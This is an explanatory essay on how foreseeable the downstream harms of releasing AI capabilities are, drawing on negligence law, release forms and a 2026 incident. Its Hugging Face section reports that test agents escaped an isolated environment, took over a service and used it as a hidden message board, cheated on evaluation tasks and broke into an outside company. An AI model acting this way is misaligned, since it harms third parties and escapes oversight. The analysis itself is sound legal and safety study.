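# Foreseeability of downstream harms from releasing powerful AI capabilities

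## What it means for a harm to be foreseeable

Foreseeability is the extent to which someone could have recognised a consequence before acting. Judges use it to decide whether a person who carelessly caused an injury must pay for it, and moral philosophers use it to work out what people can fairly be blamed for. The question also arises when a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) releases a powerful capability, meaning that it makes the capability available to anyone outside the team that built it. Much of the harm that may follow is downstream harm, which reaches people after the release through later events, uses or decisions. For example, a criminal may misuse the system, or a rival may rush out its own product. The rival's product is a second-order effect, one that arises because others react to the release.

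In 1850 an English judge, Baron Pollock, wrote that defendants should not be liable for consequences "which no reasonable man would expect to follow". In *Figuring Foreseeability*, Owen (2009) defends foreseeability as the moral core of negligence law but concedes that it gives judges very little guidance. He quotes an older complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing." The term is hard to apply partly because people use it for several properties of a harm, and partly because they don't say whose foresight they mean.

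### Five properties of a harm

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer, after reasonable inquiry, would have recognised it in advance as a real risk, whether or not the actual developer did. It is foreseen if the developer expected or considered it before acting, and intended if the developer aims at it, for its own sake or as a means to something else. A harm is possible if it could happen, and probable if it is more likely than not.

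A harm can be possible without being foreseeable, as a fire in Sydney Harbour showed. In October 1951 engineers on the ship Wagon Mound carelessly let furnace oil spill onto the water. Two days later the oil caught fire, most probably from hot metal that fell during welding at a nearby wharf, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships under repair. When the wharf's owners sued, the trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, and the claim failed.

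A harm can be foreseeable even if it is improbable. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years, and one could be expected to hit somebody perhaps once in several thousand years. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), a second lawsuit over the harbour fire, the Privy Council called the cricket injury "plainly foreseeable" although its chance was "infinitesimal". It also complained that earlier judges had used "probable" for anything from "more likely than not" down to just above a bare possibility. American judges take a similar view of probability. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1983), the Supreme Court of California described as foreseeable whatever is likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would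 take account of it in practice.

A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an AI model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, but the developer arguably could have.

A harm may also be foreseen without being intended. In the standard example, one wartime pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target knowing that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The act must be acceptable in itself, the harm must not be the means to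 the good, and the reason for accepting the harm must be grave enough to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns that a harm is never permissible merely because it was foreseen but not intended, and that plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimise the harm and look for less harmful options. Good intentions would therefore satisfy only one of the conditions for a developer who published a dangerous tool.

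A person can also intend a harm that will probably not occur, as when someone fires at a distant enemy, hoping to kill him with a lucky shot.

### Foreseeable by whom, when, after what inquiry and under what description

Unlike the other four properties, foreseeability makes no sense until we specify certain things, starting with who is supposed to foresee the harm. In the second harbour case the Privy Council asked what "a properly qualified and alert chief engineer" would have realised. The real engineer's limitations did not lower that standard. Owen illustrates the rule with an 1837 case in which a man built a hayrick close to his neighbour's cottages, and it ignited and burned them down. The court refused to judge him by whether he had honestly used his own best judgment. Owen defends this apparently harsh rule partly on practical grounds, because courts cannot know what someone was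 thinking, and partly on moral grounds, because people who want others to take care around them must accept the same standard for themselves, even for harms they never stopped to think about. For an AI release, the equivalent person is a competent developer who knows how such models behave and what other developers have already reported.

Larger organizations can foresee more harms because they see rare events happen repeatedly. A law review article, *Foreseeability Conventions*, describes how American courts in the twentieth century came to treat many harms as foreseeable that had once seemed remote, as firms grew and insurers counted accidents across whole populations. An injury that would surprise a village shopkeeper may happen every year somewhere in a national chain, and AI developers with millions of users can likewise expect rare harms to occur.

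Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on what people could have known when they acted. In *Bigbee*, the plaintiff was in a telephone booth beside a busy Los Angeles-area road in November 1974 when a drunk driver veered off the road and hit it. He could not get out because the door had jammed. Another car had struck a booth on the same spot 20 months earlier, after which the companies responsible for the booths put steel posts between them and the parking lot, but none between them and the road. The Supreme Court of California thought the earlier crash made it especially clear that a jury could find the second one foreseeable. Anyone judging foreseeability after the fact has to resist hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once it is known to have happened.

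People can avoid foreseeing many harms by not looking, so the law treats them as knowing whatever reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. The Privy Council said that the chief engineer of the Wagon Mound probably ought to have known that oil of this kind had caught fire on water before. The judges had treated the same fire as unforeseeable in a 1961 lawsuit, but in 1966, on different evidence, they treated it as foreseeable. The wharf owners who brought the first case had let their own manager restart the welding with oil all round the wharf. If they had proved that the ship's engineers could foresee a fire, they would have come close to proving the same of their manager. Under the law of New South Wales at the time, a plaintiff's own negligence defeated the whole claim, so they had little reason to press the point. A finding that nobody could have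 foreseen a harm may therefore reflect how little reason anyone had to look.

The last blank, the description of the harm, causes the most argument. *Foreseeability Conventions* credits the torts scholar Clarence Morris with the sharpest statement of the problem, which is that an accident looks unforeseeable when described in detail and foreseeable when described in general terms. In 1959 a badly moored cargo ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, knocked a second ship free and jammed with it against a drawbridge, so that water and ice backed up and flooded factories for miles upstream. Hardly anyone would have predicted that sequence, but almost anyone could have predicted that a badly moored ship might damage property along the river. The philosopher of law Michael Moore calls the existence of several true descriptions of the same harm the "multiple description problem", and he thinks it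 is fatal to the whole concept of foreseeability.

That goes too far for the present purpose. It does show that the question "was it foreseeable?" has no answer on its own, but the question becomes manageable once someone names the kind of harm, and people who plan for risks have to think in kinds of harm already. A hospital can buy a generator to prepare for power cuts without knowing which tree will fall on which cable. People can still abuse the choice of how to describe a harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence by the makers of autonomous AI systems, anticipates that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because its particular causal path was novel or obscure, and argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility.

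### Forms of release and what the developer can still undo

The way a developer releases a capability affects how much it can learn and correct afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Four broad forms are enough for most purposes. From easiest to hardest to reverse, they are internal use, access for selected partners, paid access through an interface, and open weights.

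Under internal use, staff outside the original team work with the model on the company's own machines. The developer has the most control at this stage because it can log every request and switch the model off. It also has the least evidence, because outsiders have not yet used the system and, as Solaiman observes, a single organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to understand a system's wider effects. The effects of internal use cannot always be contained. In another invented case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of computers, and switching off the model would not stop it.

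A developer that gives only selected partners access can still monitor requests and close accounts, provided that the model stays on its own servers. But it cannot see everything partners do. They may share passwords or screens, or, if they hold a copy of the model, pass on its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a 2024 workshop, warns that a model may leak even when only a small group has access. That happened in 2022 to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its maker, Stability AI, had begun a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, by first offering the model on hosted servers. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

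Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for arrangements like this, in which the developer can enforce rules on use, monitor customers and revoke their access. The developer can also limit how many requests a customer sends, update its safety filters or shut the service down. However, it sees only the requests and answers, and seldom what the customer does next. Closing an account prevents further requests but leaves the customer with the answers already received.

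Open-weight releases are different in kind because anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model once its parameters are published, and nobody can recall it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Users can also remove the safety features. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, with a closed model in which outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm after release. Only the closed model's release could be reversed. Public forums and incident reports still provide some information about open models, and companies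 that host them can monitor their own customers. But the original developer cannot decommission what other people have built on the weights, as the Partnership on AI points out.

These differences also affect when a harm has to be foreseeable. A developer that serves a model from its own machines is continually deciding whether to keep serving it, and can draw on everything it has learned since launch. A harm that no one could have foreseen in March may be foreseeable in April, while the developer can still do something about it. A developer that publishes weights makes the decision only once, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts so much emphasis on what happens before an open release.

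### A model that finds flaws in software

Suppose a laboratory has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and is considering whether to release it. Releasing it would help people find and repair those flaws. Before deciding, the staff write a short memo on the risks, which mentions criminals who might use the model to break into organisations and rivals who might speed up their own plans. The laboratory then sells access through an API, and four things follow. A criminal breaks into a hospital. The volunteers who maintain widely used free software receive more reports of flaws than they can read. A rival brings its release forward. Insurers stop offering cover against cyberattacks.

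All four effects were possible from the start. The table classifies them by the other four properties and by order, where "first" means an effect of using the model and "second" means a reaction to its release.

| Effect | Order | Probable? | Foreseen? | Foreseeable? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal breaks into a hospital | First | This hospital, no; some organisation, yes | Yes, as a kind | Yes | No |
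| Volunteer maintainers are swamped | First | Yes | No | Yes | The reports, yes; the overload, no |
| Rival brings its release forward | Second | Depends on how ready the rival is | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurers withdraw cover | Second or later | Unclear | No | Doubtful | No |

The break-in counts as first-order because the criminal uses the model itself, although he is an intervening actor, someone whose own choice stands between the release and the harm. Its probability depends heavily on how the harm is described. To use invented figures, if the laboratory has 50,000 customers and each independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of using the model for a serious break-in within a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^50,000, or about 92 per cent. The chance that any particular hospital will be the victim is still tiny. Such a gap between the two probabilities is typical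 of products with many users.

Nobody in the second case means any harm. Customers report the flaws the model finds, and together they send more reports than a few volunteers can handle. The memorandum omitted this, but a call to one maintainer would probably have revealed it, so the harm was clearly foreseeable but unforeseen. It is less clear that the harm was unintended, because the laboratory wanted people to report flaws and the harm comes from their reporting too many. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness: some side effects are so closely tied to the chosen means that it is hard to say why the agent did not intend them as well.

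The rival speeds up in response to the announcement, and might do so even if no customer ever ran the model. Withdrawing the product therefore may not restore the rival's old timetable. The faster timetable becomes a harm if the rival saves time by cutting its safety tests.

The insurers' response is the hardest to classify. They may withdraw cover in response to the release itself or only after claims like the hospital's, which would put the withdrawal a step further down the causal chain. A specialist in cyber insurance might foresee it, but a software laboratory making ordinary inquiries might not. It is also uncertain whether the withdrawal would do more harm than good, because firms without cover may suffer ruinous losses or may finally repair their systems. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for cases where there is no basis at all for judging whether an act's total consequences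 are better or worse than those of its alternative.

### Predicting a harm and answering for it

Whether a competent developer could have predicted one of these effects is a question of fact, even if the evidence is poor, and it is separate from the normative question of whether the developer should answer for it. Justice Kroninger, dissenting in *Bigbee*, separated the two questions. He noted that there is a foreseeable risk of negligent driving whenever anyone drives, but he would have imposed no duty on the companies over where they had placed the booth. In the cricket case, the club was not liable for a plainly foreseeable injury because the risk was so small that a reasonable person could disregard it. The Wagon Mound's engineer had no such defence because, although the fire risk was also small, stopping the spill would have saved money.

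People may also have to pay for harm even after taking all due care. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré went further and argued that people are responsible, in a broad sense, for all the outcomes of what they do, including unforeseeable ones, because those outcomes form part of who they are. Owen rejects this as a basis for legal liability, arguing that blame makes sense only if the person could have taken the harm into account when choosing what to do.

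In practice, people can confuse the two questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call an injury "unforeseeable" because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay. The word then expresses a judgment about liability, though it sounds like one about what could be predicted. Developers can make the same mistake when they say that no one could have foreseen a break-in, but mean that the criminal is to blame, or that he could have found the flaw with tools already on the market. The second claim is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. It may be a good reason to hold the laboratory less responsible for the harm to the hospital, but it doesn't affect whether the laboratory could have foreseen the break-in.

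## Kinds of harm and particular chains of events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) It was easy to foresee that an agent would gain unauthorised access to a computer, but nobody would have predicted the full chain of events, in which hundreds of agents traded messages through a service meant for installing software. A victim who sues over such a harm will prefer to describe it in general terms, while the developer will prefer to describe it in detail.

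American judges have faced this choice for about a century, mostly in cases about trains, ships and fires. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected (proximate cause). Foreseeability matters for duty, breach and proximate cause, but courts describe the harm more broadly at some of these stages than at others, and the rules differ from state to state.

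### Duty

The classic American case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A man with a parcel wrapped in newspaper ran for a departing train, and the guards who helped him aboard knocked the parcel loose. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock toppled some scales at the other end of the platform onto Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed Mrs Palsgraf no duty because nothing about the parcel suggested danger. The guards may have been careless towards the man whose parcel they dropped, but Cardozo thought people could be negligent only towards those they could foresee putting at risk. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. He thought her distance from the guards mattered only for proximate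 cause, where a jury could weigh it together with fairness and public policy.

The disagreement affects whether a judge or a jury decides if the harm was foreseeable. Judges rule on duty and can dismiss a claim before trial, whereas juries normally decide breach and proximate cause. Under Cardozo's approach, a developer that persuades a judge that the victim was unforeseeable never has to explain to a jury how it tested its model. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects this problem to arise with free AI services, which may later be used in ways that injure distant people nobody could have had in mind at release. Some courts might find that the developer owed those people no duty, while others would treat the matter as one of proximate cause.

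The law professor Jonathan Cardi reviewed decisions from every American jurisdiction and published the results in 2011. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* reports his finding that nearly all state courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, and often name it as the most important factor. But they disagree about what has to be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers ask about the harm, the harm to this plaintiff, the risk, or simply foreseeability in general. Most examine the plaintiff's particular injury or risk. Others ask whether the injury belongs to a class of risks that the defendant created. Even under this broader wording, judges often have to examine the details to decide whether the injury fits the class. A handful of courts consistently ask only whether the conduct created some general range of harm.

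The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law influence many judges, recommended instead in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* that courts normally presume that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of care, and leave foreseeability to the jury. Supporters say that judges had often misused foreseeability, and that it depends too much on the facts of each case to be a question of law. Courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, Kentucky and New Mexico have since stopped considering foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but courts in most states still consider it.

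### Breach

To decide breach, the jury considers how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might be, and what precautions were available. The exact injury doesn't have to be foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They will owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they exposed others to the same range of dangers.

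Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Let P be the probability of the harm, L the size of the loss, and B the burden of preventing it. A defendant who fails to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion ÷ 10,000, or $500,000 a year, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that amount each year on a precaution that removes the risk. A precaution that only halves the risk is worth up to $250,000 a year. These limits change in proportion to the probability. For a precaution that removes the risk, the limit rises to $5 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and falls to $50,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. For a new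 type of AI accident, there may be no good way to tell which of these probabilities is right.

The formula also shows why it matters how the harm is described. Suppose that the $5 billion loss could come about through any of 100 mutually exclusive chains of events, each with a probability of one in a million a year. A precaution that blocks one chain is worth $5,000 a year, while one that blocks them all is worth $500,000. A developer that considers the chains one at a time may dismiss each as too unlikely to matter, and so overlook an expected loss of $500,000 a year. It therefore makes sense to describe the harm broadly enough to include every chain that the precaution would block. For example, disconnecting a test computer from the internet prevents break-ins by every online route, including routes that nobody has thought of, so the relevant probability is that of a break-in by any online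 route.

The law requires only reasonable care. Choi expects courts to hold everyone who builds AI models, including unpaid hobbyists, to what a reasonably prudent modeller would know, but not to expect them to use cutting-edge research that isn't yet established practice. Following industry standards would not protect a developer if the whole industry was too lax. He suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers, who are negligent only if they depart from an established custom, might suit AI better for now, because methods are changing fast and experts disagree. But under that rule, a developer might be free to ignore a risk that its competitors also ignored, unless the practice was obviously unacceptable.

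A developer that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence for harm that happens anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

### Proximate cause

American courts deciding proximate cause usually ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. Two British decisions show how much the answer depends on what counts as the same general nature.

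In the first *Wagon Mound* case (1961), the Privy Council treated the harbour fire as unforeseeable. But the spilled oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which anyone could have foreseen. The Privy Council rejected an older English rule that made careless defendants liable for all the direct consequences of their actions. It held that being able to foresee the fouling did not make the ship's operators liable for the fire.

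In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, under a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy, who was eight, fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that burns were to be expected if children played with paraffin lamps, and that it didn't matter that this lamp had caused them in a surprising way.

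The decisions are consistent if the kind of damage has to be foreseeable but the sequence of events does not. But neither court explained how to tell one kind of damage from another. The wharf's owners would have won if the Privy Council had described the harm to them as "damage from spilled oil", and the boy would have lost if the House of Lords had described the harm to him as "injury by explosion".

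American courts sometimes pay more attention to the sequence of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* notes that a claim may fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the chain of events was unexpected, or because the victim was outside the area of foreseeable risk. Yet courts have held injuries foreseeable even after some very odd chains of events. In one old railway case, a collision sent an engine round a circular track into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

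The *Restatement (Third)* offers a more principled way to choose the description. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the standard example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so "injury from a gun" is too broad a description. To find the right one, the court has to ask why the defendant should have acted differently.

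### The case for describing AI harms broadly

Several legal scholars want courts to describe AI harms by kind. Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch (2025) thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch also thinks tort law needs targeted refinements for AI rather than an overhaul. Cecil Abungu discusses both scholars in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). Weil's suggestion concerns proximate cause, whereas Abungu would mainly change the law of duty.

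Courts already accept the argument's first premise, that people can be careless without being able to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. The drunk drivers and the Edinburgh manhole are both examples.

It also claims that autonomous agents are useful because they find their own ways of doing things, so their makers often cannot predict how an agent will arrive at a harmful result. But they can predict many of the results, such as cyberattacks, because researchers and companies have already published warnings about them. An injury of a kind that nobody had ever described would not be foreseeable just because agents are known to be unpredictable in general.

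The argument also rests on incentives and fairness. If victims had to show that the particular chain of events was foreseeable, a developer could defeat more of their claims by making its agents more autonomous and harder to understand. Abungu adds that the agents' unpredictability results partly from developers' own design choices. These are good reasons to hold developers liable, but they are not evidence that anyone could have predicted a harm.

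Abungu proposes that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, regardless of the particular chain of events that led to it. Courts would keep existing law where it already favours plaintiffs, replace detailed inquiries into duty with broad categories, and leave breach and proximate cause to juries, as they do now. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that work with little or no human oversight.

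Under the proposal, Oregon's courts would not have to change anything, because they in effect presume foreseeability when they decide duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let public policy defeat it. They would accept policy reasons only in extraordinary cases, such as those with serious implications for national security. New York's courts, which examine the circumstances closely before they recognise a duty, would change the most. They would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from an AI agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

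Abungu illustrates the difference with a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In New York today, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and a judge might dismiss the claim before it reached a jury. Under the proposal, to reach a jury, the family would only need to show that the death was a personal injury from a malfunctioning or misaligned agent. The jury would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the death was a foreseeable consequence of any failure to do so.

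One objection is that any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Misuse, malfunction and misalignment cover almost every way an agent could hurt someone, so foreseeability would no longer exclude much at the duty stage. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, and that restricting the change to personal injury would keep it from spreading through the rest of negligence law. This is a fair answer to the fear of unlimited liability, but it doesn't settle how broadly to describe the harm, because the jury will face the same choice when it considers proximate cause.

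Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have a different objection to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee, so making them pay for those harms is unlikely to make them more careful. Abungu answers that compensating victims is worthwhile in itself, and that liability might still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. The point about general precautions seems right, since a single precaution can block many chains of events that nobody has listed. It also suggests that a description of a harm is too broad if it doesn't help identify anything the developer could have done differently. A developer told only that "an AI system may hurt someone" could identify no precaution except not building the system, but one told that "an agent under test may reach the internet through a shared service" could identify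 several.

### A malfunction doctrine

Even if a judge recognises a duty, the victim has to show what the developer did wrong, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a malfunction doctrine to deal with this. Under it, a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of breach to reach the jury, and the jury could find for the victim without expert testimony or further proof of carelessness. The jury could also find that the developer had been careful.

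Courts already allow similar shortcuts. In many states, a clear malfunction can be circumstantial evidence that a product was defective. Under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much like a human and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet either definition. Ramakrishnan also hopes the doctrine would help victims who cannot find an expert witness, since many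 outside experts have financial or social ties to the large AI companies or depend on them for access to their models.

If courts applied res ipsa loquitur, which lets jurors infer negligence from the accident itself, victims would not have to reconstruct how the model came to misbehave in order to prove breach. But that inference is reliable only if people know from experience how such accidents usually happen, and there is little experience with new AI systems. Hindsight bias could also make jurors too quick to infer carelessness. Victims would still have to prove duty and proximate cause.

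### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main accounts of the Hugging Face incident, both from August 2026, are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

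OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the evaluation. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The table lists the warning signs OpenAI reported.

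| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, and used the same service as a message board | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym evaluation | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
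| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and repaired known flaws; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July |

In the broadest terms, an AI agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and that was foreseeable. OpenAI designed the test environment partly to prevent unauthorised network activity, so it had foreseen something close to it. Outsiders had foreseen it too. A 2024 article by van der Merwe and colleagues describes a similar imaginary accident, in which a computer worm escapes from a laboratory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 real incidents in which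 agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments.

A more specific description is that agents stuck on a cybersecurity test reached the internet through a shared service and broke into an outside company to look for answers. In April, OpenAI's staff might reasonably have thought this unlikely, although parts of it were familiar. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. It also reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

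By 7 July, when the evaluations resumed, something fitting the same description was much easier to foresee. Agents had already reached the internet through the service and had later taken control of it, and staff had noticed both. Agents that had found two serious flaws in one service were quite likely to find a third. OpenAI could reply that it had repaired the flaws it knew about and that the agents then used one nobody knew about, but that is an argument about the chain of events, much like the argument about the explosion in Edinburgh.

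OpenAI also explains that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. This is a weak defence for the company as a whole, because the responders who had traced the alert in June already knew that agents were using the service as a message board. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's own knowledge, and a reasonable inquiry on 5 July would have included asking colleagues whether anything similar had happened before.

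OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A fair judgment would allow for hindsight bias by considering how many similar alerts had been false alarms. Still, a takeover of an important internal service is hard to mistake for a false alarm.

No one could have foreseen the incident in full detail. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises METR's findings that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. OpenAI found that most agents had already obtained the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. Many carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. If developers owed a duty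 of care only when they could foresee an incident in this much detail, they would never owe one.

The description that mentions the shared service is the most useful for judging the decision to resume testing, because it points to particular precautions, such as removing the service from the evaluation or pausing until someone worked out how the agents were getting out. The warnings raised the standard of care. Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. If its probability was 1 in 1,000 in April, Hand's formula would justify spending up to $20,000 to prevent it. If the probability had risen to 1 in 20 by 7 July, the limit would be $1 million.

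Even so, Hugging Face might lose a negligence claim for reasons unrelated to foresight. Choi explains that courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, although data breaches have emerged as an exception. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering a company's database without damaging anything, forcing the company to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He thinks that tort law currently offers no redress for this, and that a court would have to create a new duty by borrowing from the federal computer crime statute. His malfunction doctrine could help Hugging Face prove breach, since a human who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. But neither that doctrine nor Abungu's proposal, which covers only personal injury, could supply the missing duty.

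### Testing and release

The break-in happened during internal testing, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI, rather than a customer or criminal, chose the tasks, decided which safeguards to switch off, and ran the agents on infrastructure it controlled. It could therefore discover what was going wrong much more easily than a developer can after a release, and it has less excuse for not knowing.

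OpenAI also cannot use several defences that might work after a release. It cannot say that a user misused the model, or that another company retrained it and changed its behaviour, which Choi considers one of the stronger arguments for calling a harm unforeseeable. He is much less impressed by the argument that the model itself was an intervening actor. However, victims of an escape from testing have fewer claims to choose from. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover such escapes but product liability cannot.

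The incident is weaker evidence about how released models will behave, because the agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, though this is the company's own assessment. It would offer little reassurance about open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Now that the reports are public, a developer that runs similar tests could hardly claim that an escape through a shared service was unforeseeable, even if its agents used a flaw that nobody had seen before.

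## How well the harms of AI releases have been predicted

After almost any AI incident, someone can find an earlier warning that fits it. For example, van der Merwe and colleagues' imaginary computer worm fits the break-in at Hugging Face. Such matches show little about how well people predict harm, because people don't look for the warnings that did not come true. A fairer test starts with predictions that people wrote down in advance and counts both those that came true and those that did not.

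A prediction about a release can cover the kind of harm, its timing, its size and who will suffer it, and each of these should be scored separately. Suppose a developer warns that criminals will use its model to write fraudulent emails within a year, that the losses will reach $100 million, and that most victims will be elderly. If criminals start three years later and take $5 million, mostly from small firms, the developer was right about the kind of harm but wrong about the timing, size and victims. Separate scores are useful because different decisions depend on different parts of the prediction. A company choosing which safeguards to build mainly needs to know the kind of harm, while one deciding whether a six-month delay would help needs to know the timing.

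A forecast is easiest to score when it includes a probability. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave a harm an 80 per cent probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the harm happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A warning that a model "could" help criminals can't be scored, because neither outcome contradicts it.

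### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could often continue an opening passage fluently for a page or more, although even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It added that there might be others the company could not yet anticipate.

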